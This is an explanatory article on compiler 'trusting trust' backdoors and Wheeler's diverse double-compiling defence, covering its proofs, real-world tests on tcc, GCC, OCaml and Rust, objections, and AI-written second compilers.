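In a 1998 message, Spencer suggested that several sites compile the same source for an ordinary program and compare checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents. Compilers need a different method, because two compilers normally produce different bytes from the same source. He proposed compiling the compiler's source with both, using each result to compile that source again, and comparing the final outputs.

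Let c be the suspect compiler and t a second compiler of different origin. Spencer compares their first outputs, c(s) and t(s), to machines built from the same blueprints by two manufacturers who "have painted them different colors". As in the self-rebuild test, c(s) and t(s) should give the same output when each compiles s.

| | Suspect compiler is H | Suspect compiler is X | Second compiler, honest |
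|---|---|---|---|
| First compilation of s | H | X | A, which behaves as s specifies |
| Second compilation of s | H | X | H |

If the suspect is X, the final outputs are X and H, which don't match. Spencer says that any difference means either a serious bug or an infection in one of the two compilers, but it doesn't identify which one. The second compiler can produce slow programs, since they are used only for this test, and it could even be an interpreter.

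Draper and McDermott wanted to replace the suspect compiler, while Spencer used a second compiler to check it. An attacker could pass this check only by corrupting both compilers in a compatible way, so Spencer asked that their origins be "as different as possible".

Spencer gave no proof, reported no trial, and did not state the conditions under which a match would be good evidence. According to Wheeler, Spencer got the idea from a 1970 exercise by McKeeman and colleagues for finding compiler defects, never pursued it, and eventually forgot it.

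Later proposals in Wheeler's review lacked part of Spencer's idea. Lee in 2000 and Luzar in 2003 described rebuilding with a different compiler but did not say that the final binaries should be identical. Magdsick in 2003 and Mohring in 2004 relied on different versions or copies of the same compiler, all of which could descend from one infected binary.

### Goerigk's correct source and malicious binary

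A mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance about source code than a careful reader can, but Wolfgang Goerigk of the University of Kiel showed in *Compiler Verification Revisited* (2000) that such a proof does not rule out the attack. Goerigk used ACL2, a program that checks proofs about functions written in a form of Lisp. *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006) reconstructs Goerigk's example with its code.

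The compiler translates a small subset of Lisp for an imaginary machine with six instructions. The machine keeps its values on a stack, where instructions add and remove values at the top. For a function that adds 1 to its argument, the compiler produces four instructions:

- `PUSHV 0` puts a copy of the argument on top of the stack.
- `PUSHC 1` puts the number 1 on top of that.
- `OPR +` replaces those two values with their sum.
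- `POP 1` removes the original argument from beneath the result.

Let C(p) be the translation that the compiler's source prescribes for a program p. The theorem covers every well-formed program p and every suitable input x:

If running C(p) on x gives a result, that result is the one p specifies for x.

Under the theorem, a compiled program may stop with an error, for instance when the machine runs out of memory, but it never returns a wrong answer. The proof is by induction on the depth of function calls and on the structure of expressions. Würthinger says the proof takes more than 100 smaller theorems and is more complex than the compiler.

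A compiler is defined by its source, but a machine can run only its binary. In *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, slides for an October 2000 workshop, Goerigk divides the task of proving a compiler correct into three steps: proving that the translation method is correct, that the compiler's source implements it, and that the binary implements the source. For the last step he found "virtually nothing, only demands". In practice, developers used the self-rebuild test instead.

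His counterexample passes that test. Let s be the source that he proved correct. The attacker copies s, adds two conditions to the copy, and compiles it with any correct compiler. The resulting binary, m\*, behaves like X. It outputs itself when given s, harmful code when given one chosen program such as `login`, and a correct translation of anything else. It reproduces itself from a stored copy, as Thompson's program does. Würthinger's version uses the number 2000 to mark the gaps to fill.

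A developer who uses m\* to build the proved compiler from s therefore gets m\* at every stage, and the self-rebuild test succeeds. Goerigk adds that m\* would pass the standard validation tests for compilers, because it compiles nearly every program correctly.

The proof about the source code s remains valid. It would extend to the binary only if the starting compiler had translated s correctly. The starting compiler here, m\*, did not, and the self-rebuild test cannot establish that a starting compiler did. Thompson asserted in 1984 that verifying source code would not protect against such a compiler. By 2000, Goerigk could report a mechanical proof, carried out in ACL2, that source verification is insufficient even when combined with this test.

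The counterexample is also very fragile. m\* recognises s by checking whether the input matches it exactly, so a developer who renamed one variable in s would get a clean compiler. Goerigk's argument still holds, because it needs only one malicious binary for the exact text that he proved correct. Fragility may even matter less for a proved compiler than for an ordinary one, because its developers have a reason to leave the source alone: they have to repair the proof whenever they change it.

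Goerigk proposed checking the binary as well, by comparing its code with what the proved translation rules prescribe. Wheeler considers this too laborious for large compilers that optimise heavily, although later projects have extended machine-checked proofs towards the binary. In a 1997 work that Wheeler quotes, Goerigk had briefly considered an easier check, writing that an equal result from an independent implementation "might perhaps increase confidence". But he wanted a guarantee, and he did not explain what would make an implementation independent.

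## How diverse double-compiling works

Spencer had suggested using a second compiler as a check, but he did not state the conditions under which the check would be reliable. Wheeler stated those conditions and named the method diverse double-compiling (DDC). His 2005 paper covers compilers that compile themselves, and his 2009 dissertation extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler.

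### The procedure

The tester has a compiler binary and the source code that supposedly describes it. In the dissertation, Wheeler uses these names:

- **cA** is the compiler under test, the binary that may contain a backdoor.
- **sA** is the source code that supposedly describes cA.
- **sP** is the source code of the parent compiler, which supposedly built cA. It is often an older version of sA, or sA itself.
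- **cT** is the trusted compiler, an independent binary that the tester assumes does not carry the same backdoor as cA.

The test has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = cT(sP).
2. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: stage2 = stage1(sA).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If the two files are identical and certain assumptions hold, cA corresponds to sA.

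These steps repeat the history that the supplier claims for cA. According to that history, a grandparent compiler, cGP, built the parent binary cP, and cP built cA:

```
Claimed history:   cP     = cGP(sP)     cA     = cP(sA)
DDC:               stage1 = cT(sP)      stage2 = stage1(sA)
```

DDC changes only the compiler at the start. The tester never runs cA during these steps, so a backdoor in cA cannot influence stage2.

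Wheeler strongly recommends a regeneration check first, in which the tester uses the original tools to repeat the steps claimed to have produced cA and sees whether they produce it again. He compares this to the control in an experiment. The check often fails for innocent reasons, because many organisations do not record everything they would need to rebuild a binary exactly. An infected compiler can pass, so the check is only a preparation for DDC.

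### Why one compilation is not enough

Two compilers normally produce different bytes from the same source, so if sA were compiled only once, with cT, the result would almost always differ from cA, even if cA had no trap door.

Wheeler explains the second compilation with a small C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two good compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. A compiler is also a program, one whose output is a binary. So stage1 and the parent binary cP may have different bytes, but if both behave as sP specifies, they must produce the same output from the same input. DDC compiles sA with stage1 and compares the result with the binary that cP supposedly produced from sA.

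The two compilers don't need to produce code for the same kind of processor. Suppose sP and sA describe a compiler for ordinary PCs, and cT produces code for the Motorola 68000, an incompatible processor. Then stage1 runs only on a 68000 machine, but it still produces PC code because it was compiled from sP. Its output, stage2, can therefore match a cA that runs on a PC.

Wheeler lists the belief that DDC expects different compilers to produce identical binaries among the hardest misconceptions to shake. The 2005 paper may have reinforced it with a sentence that mistakenly says the output of the first compilation should be identical to the compiler under test. On his web page, Wheeler explains that the sentence should have referred to the output of the regeneration check.

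### An honest compiler and an infected one

The simplest case is a compiler that is its own parent, so sP and sA are the same source code, s. Let T be the trusted compiler. As before, H is the honest binary, with H(s) = H, and X is the infected one, with X(s) = X. The tester has either H or X and doesn't know which.

1. T(s) gives a new binary, T1, which behaves as s specifies.
2. T1(s) gives H, for the same reason as in the self-rebuild test.
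3. The tester compares H with the binary under test. If that binary is H, the files match. If it is X, they differ.

The self-rebuild test could not distinguish H from X because it started from the suspect binary. DDC starts from a different compiler, so the tester gets a copy of H to compare with the suspect binary.

Suppose T carries the same backdoor as X. When T compiles s, it recognises the source and adds the backdoor to its output. The result, T1\*, has different bytes from X because T translated it, but behaves as X does. Compiling s with X produces X, so compiling s with T1\* also produces X. If the binary under test is X, the comparison succeeds and the tester wrongly concludes that X corresponds to s.

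The outcome depends on what T does when it compiles s:

| Trusted compiler T | Result of the second compilation | If the binary under test is H | If the binary under test is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no backdoor | H | Match | Mismatch |
| Has a backdoor that affects only other programs | H | Match | Mismatch |
| Adds the same backdoor as X when it compiles s | X | Mismatch | Match, wrongly |
| Adds a different self-reproducing backdoor when it compiles s | Some other infected compiler | Mismatch | Mismatch |

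To defeat the test, an attacker must make T recognise the source of a different compiler and add a backdoor that leads to exactly the same bytes as the one in X. If the outputs differ by even one bit, the comparison fails and the tester has a reason to investigate.

### When the parent has different source code

Many compilers were built with a different compiler, such as an earlier version. Suppose a supplier built version 7 with version 6, and let s6 and s7 be their sources. The tester first computes cT(s6) and then uses the result to compile s7. Using s7 for both steps could produce a false alarm. If version 7 introduced a new optimisation, the tester's final binary would be compiled with it and the supplier's would not, so the two could differ even without a trap door.

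The general form also works when two compilers build each other, as in Wheeler's example of a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java. The tester picks one to check and uses an independent compiler to break the circular dependency.

If the parent compiler's source, sP, differs from the source of the compiler under test, reviewers have to read both, because a backdoor written openly in sP will pass into stage1 and may pass from there into stage2. An attacker could exploit this by adding a self-reproducing backdoor to s6 and removing it from s7. The version 6 binary would then infect version 7, although s7 is clean. In the test, cT would translate s6 faithfully, so cT(s6) would contain the same backdoor and the final files would match despite the infection.

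Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack because the malicious text appears in only some versions. Reviewers can prevent it by examining every change between versions, but they would miss it if they compared only the oldest source with the newest. When a compiler is its own parent, they have just one source to review.

### What "trusted" means

Wheeler calls a program trusted if the tester has justified confidence that it contains no triggers and payloads that would affect the result of DDC. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of being believed safe, since cT may put backdoors into every other program it compiles, provided it translates sP faithfully. Wheeler also distinguishes "trusted" from "trustworthy". A trusted program is one that somebody relies on, with or without good evidence, and a tester should choose a compiler that there is good evidence for relying on.

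cT has only one program to compile correctly, so it doesn't need to support the whole programming language. If sP never uses decimal fractions, cT can lack them. But it must support everything that sP does use, including any unofficial extensions of the language. If sP relies on a detail that the official standard leaves open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function, cT must treat that detail as sP expects.

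A tester can combine several tools to meet these requirements. For example, a small program could rewrite the unusual parts of sP before an existing compiler translates it. Both programs then count as part of cT, and the tester has to trust both.

The definition also covers the computers and operating systems that run the test, the program that compares the files, and the method of obtaining cA and the source code. An infected operating system could run a corrupted compiler but supply a clean one whenever somebody tried to read the file, so the tester would check a binary that nobody uses. Wheeler's remedy is to shut down the machine and read the file directly from its storage.

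Even a reliable cT may not be able to replace cA, because it may lack features that users need. Building every new version of cA with cT would only move the trust to cT, which was Wheeler's objection to Draper's and McDermott's methods.

### A match implies correspondence

The 2005 paper argued for the method informally. For the dissertation, Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The main theorem is:

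*If stage2 = cA, then cA corresponds to sA.*

The full version also names the programming languages and the machines involved. Leaving these out, let acc(c, s) mean that compiler binary c translates source s accurately, and let corr(e, s) mean that binary e corresponds to source s. The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. **acc(cT, sP).** The trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately.
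2. **For every compiler c, if acc(c, sP), then acc(c(sP), sA).** The parent's source describes a compiler that, once somebody has compiled it accurately, translates sA accurately.
3. **For every compiler c and source s, if acc(c, s), then corr(c(s), s).** An accurate translation corresponds to its source. This in effect defines correspondence.

Together with the definitions stage1 = cT(sP) and stage2 = stage1(sA), they give the proof:

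- By assumptions 1 and 2, cT(sP) translates sA accurately. cT(sP) is stage1, so acc(stage1, sA).
- By assumption 3, stage1(sA) corresponds to sA. stage1(sA) is stage2, so corr(stage2, sA).
- If stage2 = cA, the two are the same binary, so corr(cA, sA).

The proof does not depend on where cA came from. Even if the supplier's account of its history is false or an attacker has replaced the file, cA does what stage2 does as long as the two are identical byte for byte.

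In each of the two cases above where the test wrongly passed, one of the assumptions was false. A trusted compiler with the same backdoor as X violates assumption 1, and a parent with a backdoor in its source violates assumption 2. Reviewers can check assumption 2 by reading sP, but assumption 1 is harder to check because it concerns a binary.

### An honest history implies a match

The main theorem would be useless if stage2 never equalled cA in practice. Wheeler therefore also proved that stage2 = cA if the compiler's claimed history is true and certain other conditions hold.

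This proof keeps the assumption that cT translates sP accurately, so stage1 corresponds to sP. It adds the assumptions that the parent binary cP corresponds to sP and that cP produced cA from sA. Finally, it requires sP to describe a program that is deterministic and portable when its input is sA. Deterministic means that the program always gives the same output for the same input, and portable means that it does so on each of the machines involved.

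The binaries cP and stage1 both correspond to sP and both receive sA as input, so their outputs, cA and stage2 respectively, must be identical.

Wheeler illustrates portability with a C program that reads a whole number and adds 1. Given 5, it must print 6 on every machine, but given 2,147,483,648, it may print different results on different machines, because the C standard guarantees only that an ordinary integer variable can hold 16-bit numbers. A compiler whose output depended on such a calculation could fail the test without containing a backdoor.

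Only the parent compiler's source, sP, has to describe a deterministic compiler. cT can use random numbers and produce a different stage1 each time, and every stage1 will still produce the same stage2 as long as it is an accurate translation of sP. The main theorem doesn't assume determinism, so a nondeterministic parent compiler can cause a false alarm but cannot by itself make an infected compiler pass.

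The second theorem also doesn't require sP to be free of mistakes. If an error in the parent's source affects the translation of sA, then cP and stage1 will both make that error, and their outputs will still match.

Wheeler's second theorem assumes, among other things, that cP corresponds to sP. His third theorem proves this for cases where the grandparent compiler cGP accurately translated sP to produce cP. He kept the two theorems separate because a compiler may have no grandparent, for example if someone translated its first version by hand.

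### What the machine checking adds

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, the slides for his dissertation defence, gives the size of each proof:

| What the proof establishes | Assumptions, including definitions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| If stage2 equals cA, then cA corresponds to sA | 5 | 19 |
| If the claimed history is true and sP is deterministic and portable, stage2 equals cA | 9 | 30 |
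| If an accurate grandparent compiler built cP from sP, then cP corresponds to sP | 3 | 10 |

Wheeler's early handwritten proofs did not allow for compilers running on different machines, and he found them hard to check or change. He then switched to Prover9, which searches for proofs, and a separate program, Ivy, checked every step. Ivy has been proved sound in ACL2, the system that Goerigk used for his compiler.

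He also had to rule out contradictions among the assumptions, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. For each proof, a third program, Mace4, found an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which shows that they are consistent. Between 2010 and 2014, Wheeler used Mace4 to show that all but one of the assumptions are independent, meaning that they do not follow from the others. He believes that the last one is independent too, but has not proved it. The theorems do not rely on independence, which only means that no assumption is redundant.

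The formal work also made the claim more precise. In 2005, Wheeler had written that the final files would be identical if and only if the source accurately represented the binary. While formalising this, he found that he needed more than one proof, because a match implies that the source and binary correspond, but they can also correspond without a match. For example, somebody could add unused bytes to the end of an uncorrupted compiler. It would still behave as its source specifies, but it would no longer be identical to stage2.

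These checks leave very little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions hold for a particular test. The main proof is short because it assumes that cT translates sP accurately, and no logic program can confirm this from just the name of a compiler and its supplier.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that nothing is hidden in the binary, but the source may still be harmful. Wheeler mentions Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which by default inserted calls for collecting usage data into the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect this behaviour, because a compiler that does this can still match its own source.

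Somebody therefore still has to read the source, which can be difficult when an attacker has disguised the harmful part. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to insert two lines into the Linux source that contained `=`, which changes a value in C, where a reader would expect `==`, which only compares two values. The Linux developers noticed because their records of changes did not agree, and they then recognised the lines as an attack. A successful DDC test makes such review more useful because it shows that the binary corresponds to the source people read.

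The result applies only to the file the tester compared. Another copy of the same version may be infected, so Wheeler recommends publishing a cryptographic hash of the tested binary and its source. Such a hash is a checksum that in practice nobody can reproduce with a different file, so other users can check whether they have the same binary without repeating the test.

The result also covers only the programs that the tester included in cA. GCC, for instance, outputs assembly language and passes it to a separate assembler, which could contain its own backdoor. A tester can treat the assembler, or even the whole operating system, as part of the compiler under test, but needs the source code of everything included.

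### What a mismatch can mean

If stage2 differs from cA, at least one assumption of the second theorem is false. The theorem doesn't identify which one. An attacker may have replaced cA, or infected the parent that built it, or infected cT. But there are many innocent explanations:

- **Different source or settings.** The supplier may have used another version of the parent, another library or other compiler options.
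- **Changing inputs.** Random numbers and parallel threads can affect a compiler's output, and some compilers also put the current time into it. Some Java compilers sorted part of their output by values derived from memory addresses, which can change from one run to the next.
- **Mistakes in a compiler.** cT or the grandparent may have translated sP wrongly.
- **Later changes to the file.** Many Linux systems ran a tool called prelink, which modifies installed binaries so that they start faster. A tester has to copy the compiler before this happens.
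- **Reused results.** A program called ccache saves the output of earlier compilations. If it mistakes cT for another compiler, it may return an old result instead of running cT.

The regeneration check helps narrow the search. If the original tools can't reproduce cA either, the tester should first find out what is missing from the build instructions or what varies between runs. If they can but DDC still fails, the tester has to trace the differences between the binaries back through the build, which can take a long time for a large compiler.

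Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that even a small difference between the binaries, such as a date, is harmless when an attacker may have designed it to look that way. He prefers to remove the cause of the difference, for example by setting the clock to the same time for both builds or by comparing the files before a tool adds the date.

### How diversity supports the choice of cT

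A tester could justify confidence in cT with a mathematical proof about its binary, but few compilers have one. Applying DDC to cT would require another trusted compiler, and the tester would then have to justify confidence in that one. Wheeler's usual solution is diversity, which means choosing a cT and a test environment that differ from cA and its environment in ways that make a shared backdoor unlikely.

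Ideally, cT and cA share no code, and no version of cA has ever compiled cT or any of its ancestors. Otherwise an infected cA could have planted code in cT that recognises cA's source years later. Wheeler thinks such an attack would be difficult, since developers usually bootstrap a compiler early in its life, when an attacker may not know it exists. It also helps if separate organisations develop the two compilers, because an attacker then has to get into both.

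**Different age.** An old compiler is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at a compiler written later. This argument works only if the old binary is genuine, and an attacker could have altered a copy downloaded today. Wheeler therefore prefers protected original disks or tapes, and suggests comparing copies that different people have kept. A cT newer than cA gives less assurance, because its makers could have studied cA. An older version of cA is a weak choice, because both may descend from the same infected binary.

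A backdoor may be in the operating system or a library instead of the compiler, or it may work only on one type of processor. Running the test on different hardware with a different operating system guards against both. An emulator provides some of the same benefit, although an attacker could have corrupted it. Wheeler adds that the test machine should do nothing else and have little or no network access.

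The tester can make Draper's and McDermott's disguises part of cT by rewriting sP before compiling it, or even translating it into another programming language. If the rewriting accidentally changes what the compiler does, it will probably cause a mismatch, which the tester can then investigate.

Confidence that cT is free of the relevant backdoor comes from how much an attacker would have had to do, not from a calculated probability. Wheeler says that passing the test with an unproved cT is not a mathematical proof, "but more like a legal one".

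The tester has an advantage because they can choose or write cT after the attacker has infected cA. To be sure of avoiding detection, the attacker would have to infect every compiler that a tester might choose, and each would need a backdoor that leads to exactly the same bytes when it compiles sP.

A tester can also repeat DDC with several trusted compilers, and a single uncompromised one is enough to expose the attack. How much each repetition adds depends on how different the compilers are.

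## Tests of diverse double-compiling and objections to it

Wheeler proved what a tester can conclude from DDC, but his proofs don't show whether anyone can carry it out on a real compiler. In 2004 one contributor to a GCC mailing list knew of no attempt to try it, and another wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler published the first test in 2005 and added two more in his dissertation.

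| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler (tcc) 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Match, after small changes to tcc's source |
| Goerigk's clean Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Match |
| Goerigk's malicious Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Mismatch |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel C++ Compiler 11.0 | Match, after a correction to GCC's build |

### The Tiny C Compiler

For the first attempt Wheeler chose Fabrice Bellard's tcc because he wanted a small, fast, open-source compiler. He used GCC to build tcc 0.9.20 and then worked up through 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, the binary under test. GCC was also the trusted compiler. If it had inserted a self-reproducing backdoor into tcc, both the binary under test and the one built for comparison would have contained the backdoor, and they would still have matched. The test could therefore show that the procedure works, but not that tcc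 was free of backdoors.

At first the files differed, and Wheeler traced the difference to two innocent causes.

The first was a bug in how tcc handles small numbers. An instruction can store a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To find out whether a number fits, tcc cuts it down to one byte, widens it again and checks that it is unchanged. For example, −36 is `ffffffdc` in hexadecimal. Cutting it down leaves `dc`, and widening it correctly restores the leading `f`s. GCC compiled this check correctly, but tcc 0.9.22 left out the widening, so its version of the check failed for negative numbers. As a result, the tcc built by GCC wrote one instruction as `2b 4d dc`, while the tcc built by tcc wrote the equivalent but longer `2b 8d dc ff ff ff`.

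The second cause was that tcc stored one type of floating-point number in 12 bytes but set only the 10 that the number occupied. For the value 0.0, the tcc built by GCC left `c9` in the last byte, and the tcc built by tcc left zero. Programs ignore the two unused bytes, but the difference showed up in the bit-for-bit comparison.

Each cause broke an assumption of Wheeler's second theorem, which gives the conditions under which an honest history guarantees a match. Because of the widening bug, an ancestor of the binary had mistranslated tcc's source. The unset bytes made tcc's output depend on something other than its source and input. Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and the two chains then produced identical files. To cover the original 0.9.22 as well, he treated it as a later version of the patched one. He read the changes in reverse, saw nothing malicious in them, and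 compiled once more.

Tcc's own to-do list already mentioned the widening bug, but Wheeler discovered this only after tracking it down himself.

### Goerigk's two Lisp compilers

Daniel Menascé, one of Wheeler's dissertation directors, asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wheeler took a pair of compilers that Goerigk had written to show that a proof about source code does not rule out the attack, and adapted them to run on ordinary Lisp systems. The two compilers produced identical code for a factorial program, and each reproduced itself from the clean source. But when compiling a dummy login program that returns the words "this is the correct login", the malicious compiler changed "correct" to "incorrect".

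DDC produced a binary identical to the clean compiler and different from the malicious one. When Wheeler listed the differences, he found that the malicious binary contained the full source of both the login program and the compiler, under the names `LOGIN-SOURCE` and `COMPILER-SOURCE`.

This test was the only one Wheeler ran on a compiler known to be infected. Larger infected compilers should also produce a mismatch, because it follows from the method, but the mismatch may be harder to interpret. It was easy to interpret here because Goerigk's compiler produces readable text for an imaginary machine, and he had made no effort to disguise the trap door.

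### GCC

Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. He failed, even with help from Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat, because Fedora had not recorded everything needed to rebuild the binary and some steps depended on software it did not distribute.

Wheeler therefore built his own binary to test. He chose Intel's compiler as the trusted one. It came from a separate organisation, and because it was proprietary, Intel could not legally have included much of GCC's source. But Intel's compiler could not compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, and Fedora's GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1. He settled on GCC 3.0.4, and tested only its C compiler, without the assembler and linker.

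The build process caused more trouble than the compilers did. The finished binary contained the name of its build directory, so Wheeler had to use the same directory name for both builds. GCC's build instructions also used an old form of a standard command, which newer systems misinterpreted.

The last problem took much longer to find. The build should have recompiled GCC's libiberty library at every stage, but it copied the library from stage 1 to stage 2, so the final binary mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler forced the build to recompile libiberty, every file matched.

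This result shows that DDC works on a large production compiler. It provides no evidence about the copies of GCC that people were using, because Wheeler had built the binary himself for the test.

### GNU Mes, OCaml and Rust

GNU Mes consists of a small C compiler and a Scheme interpreter, and its developers intend it as a starting point for building larger systems. At a meeting in Marrakesh, developers from three software distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, each built Mes with a different major version of GCC, then used the result to build Mes again. All three obtained the same final binary, according to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019). Further work with tcc also produced that binary.

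Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC outside his own work, but says it adds only limited confidence. The three versions of GCC may share an infected ancestor, and the three distributions have many components in common. Reproducible Builds also called the work an early step, and planned to add Microsoft's C compiler and Clang, another widely used compiler.

Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), in *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, tested a binary that other people had distributed. The compiler for the language OCaml is written in OCaml, so its developers supply a ready-made binary along with the source. To check the one for version 4.07.1, the three researchers wrote an independent route to it, called Camlboot:

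1. A small compiler, written in Scheme, compiles an interpreter for OCaml. The interpreter is written in a simple subset of OCaml, which is all that the small compiler has to support.
2. The interpreter runs the official compiler's source, which compiles itself. This gives stage1.
3. Stage1 compiles the official source again, and the researchers compare the result with the distributed binary.

The files matched bit for bit. Courant and colleagues conclude that the distributed binary is free of the trusting-trust attack. Their conclusion depends on the C compiler and the Scheme system they used, since a backdoor in either could have invalidated the test by producing the same bytes.

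The final version of Camlboot took less than two person-months to write, not counting earlier designs. The interpreter has about 3,000 lines and is extremely slow. In one measurement, the official compiler ran 27,500 times faster as a native program than under the interpreter. The whole process still takes less than four hours. Newer versions of OCaml are harder to check in this way because, from 4.08 on, the build also needs a parser generator written in OCaml.

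Language developers had also told the researchers about two innocent bugs that survived in this way from one compiler binary to the next, one in a small Scheme system and one in an early version of Caml, OCaml's predecessor. DDC can reveal these too.

The evidence for Rust is less complete. John Hodge's mrustc is a second Rust compiler, written in C++, that exists mainly to build the official one, rustc. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, dated May 2025, lists five versions of rustc that it can build, up to 1.74.0, describes the process as "tested and validated", and says that all but the oldest version are fully repeatable.

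Android has published a script that builds rustc 1.20 twice, once starting from a rustc 1.19 made by mrustc and once from the official 1.19, and then compares the results. Android's instructions are to delete the files and start again if the results differ, so its developers evidently expected them to match. David Tolnay extended a chain from mrustc to the latest rustc of the time. In the forum thread *Compile rustc entirely from sources, no binaries*, he wrote that his binaries did not yet match the official releases. He hoped that they would once rustc's builds became more reproducible, and that several organisations would then run the chain independently and publish their results.

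### Does DDC only move the trust?

The most common objection to DDC is that the tester still has to trust a compiler, and has only chosen a different one. That would be true if the tester replaced the suspect compiler with the trusted one, but DDC uses the trusted compiler to check the suspect one, so an attacker must corrupt both in matching ways to avoid detection.

A reader of Schneier's 2006 post on DDC replied that somebody facing such a capable attacker might struggle to obtain an independent compiler. The objection is fair for compilers downloaded over a network that the attacker controls, but weaker for a compiler that the tester writes or gets from an old disk.

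Andrius raised a different objection in *diverse double-compilation*, a 2023 mailing-list thread, arguing that if the first compiler in the chain can be trusted, so can everything built from it, and the comparison is unnecessary. Wheeler's proof supports the first part of this argument. It establishes that stage2 corresponds to its source before introducing the comparison with cA, so a tester who is certain of cT can use stage2 without making that comparison.

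Few testers have that certainty, and the comparison helps the rest because it also tests cT. If somebody has corrupted cT in a way that affects stage2, the files will differ unless cA has a matching backdoor. A match also shows existing users of cA that their binary is sound, so they don't have to replace it.

In a 2022 discussion of Rust, a reader argued that making an attack less probable does not eliminate it. The commenter mjg59 (2022), in *Compiling Rust with GCC*, answered that a tester could write a trivial assembler directly in machine code and build up to a modern compiler. This would replace much of the argument from probability with a series of programs that people can inspect.

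### Determinism and optimisation

Other readers of Schneier's post objected that compiling the same source twice often gives different binaries. Wheeler's second theorem requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, but he considers this a mild requirement. Developers already want deterministic compilers, because a compiler that behaves differently each time is hard to debug. The compiler may still use random numbers if the user can set the starting value, and it may run several threads at once if their timing doesn't affect the output. Anyone can check whether a compiler is deterministic by compiling a file twice and comparing the results.

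One reader suspected that differences in optimisation would pass from each compiler to the one it compiles. These differences affect how stage1 runs, but stage1's source code still determines how it optimises the code it generates.

However, such differences can reach the output by accident, as happened with tcc's unset bytes. An attacker gains little from this, because a leftover byte will almost never turn a mismatch into a match. But the tester has to trace every false alarm. Wheeler found this extremely time-consuming for GCC, and Tolnay's Rust binaries still failed to match the official ones. This may be one reason DDC has not become routine. In the 2023 thread that Andrius joined, the researcher Martin Monperrus was still looking for a ready-made way to apply it to GCC.

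### When no second compiler exists

Some languages have only one compiler, and some compilers use features that no other compiler supports. Wheeler replies that a tester can adapt an existing compiler or write a limited new one.

Camlboot supports his argument because it omits the type checker, the part of a compiler that rejects programs which misuse data. The official source is already known to pass that check, and an OCaml program behaves the same way without it. Mrustc similarly omits Rust's checks on how long references to data remain valid.

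But this saving depends on the language. In Haskell, for example, the types help determine what a program does, so an interpreter could not skip them. Courant and colleagues report that nobody had yet built GHC, Haskell's main compiler, without an earlier GHC binary. The most elaborate attempt got an old Haskell compiler running, but that compiler lacked features that GHC's source needs.

Wheeler warns that patents, or copyright on the interfaces between programs, could also stop people from writing a second compiler, even where it is technically easy.

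### Linkers, operating systems and chips

A clean compiler is little help if the linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished program, adds a backdoor afterwards. One of Schneier's readers described an infected operating system that alters a clean compiler in memory each time the compiler runs. The compiler's file would correctly pass DDC because the file itself is clean.

Wheeler answers with a broad definition of "compiler", which can include the linker, the libraries, the operating system and even all the software that runs at startup. A different system then rebuilds all of it from source.

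The theorems cover this case, but the work grows with the amount of software to rebuild and review. In 2009 Wheeler listed applying the technique to an entire operating system as future work. He also suggested storing fewer binaries. Bellard had shown that tcc could compile the Linux kernel from source each time a computer started, which left much less to check.

Gadi Evron, a security researcher, argued in a 2009 exchange that the chain of trust continues in both directions until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some set of components, but denied that this faith is blind if they have checked the components against an independent system. Evron answered that they would then be trusting the second system. Both are right, because DDC still requires people to trust something, but it forces an attacker to compromise two systems instead of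 one.

Hardware is more difficult. A processor's microcode and a computer's start-up program are software, so DDC applies to them directly. For the chip itself, Wheeler identifies two main obstacles:

- **Comparing chips.** Two files are either identical or not, but two good chips have different small defects. A tester would need something like an electron microscope and a rule for which differences matter. Even then, the result would apply only to the chip examined.
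- **Knowing what should be there.** Manufacturers alter designs in ways they don't disclose, and contracts often forbid a chip's designers from seeing the parts they have bought from others.

He considers a chip that secretly corrupts the manufacture of later chips much less likely than the software attack, because manufacturing equipment usually works at too low a level to recognise a design. A simpler hardware backdoor is more plausible. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated one that needed as little as a single added logic gate. DDC currently offers no practical protection against such backdoors.

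### Second compilers written by AI

Writing a second compiler used to take months or years of expert work, but an experiment Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests it can now be much cheaper. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks without internet access. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and cost just under $20,000. It can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

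A compiler can pass such suites and still contain many errors. According to one report, this compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Both tools generate random C programs and come from the research group of Regehr, a compiler researcher. The report prompted Regehr (2026) to run YARPGen himself. He reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, to repair. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no mistranslation.

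Many of the 11 bugs involved converting numbers between sizes, or between signed and unsigned forms. The widening bug that had disrupted Wheeler's test of tcc was of the same kind. Regehr expects the compiler to have more bugs in parts of C that his tools do not generate.

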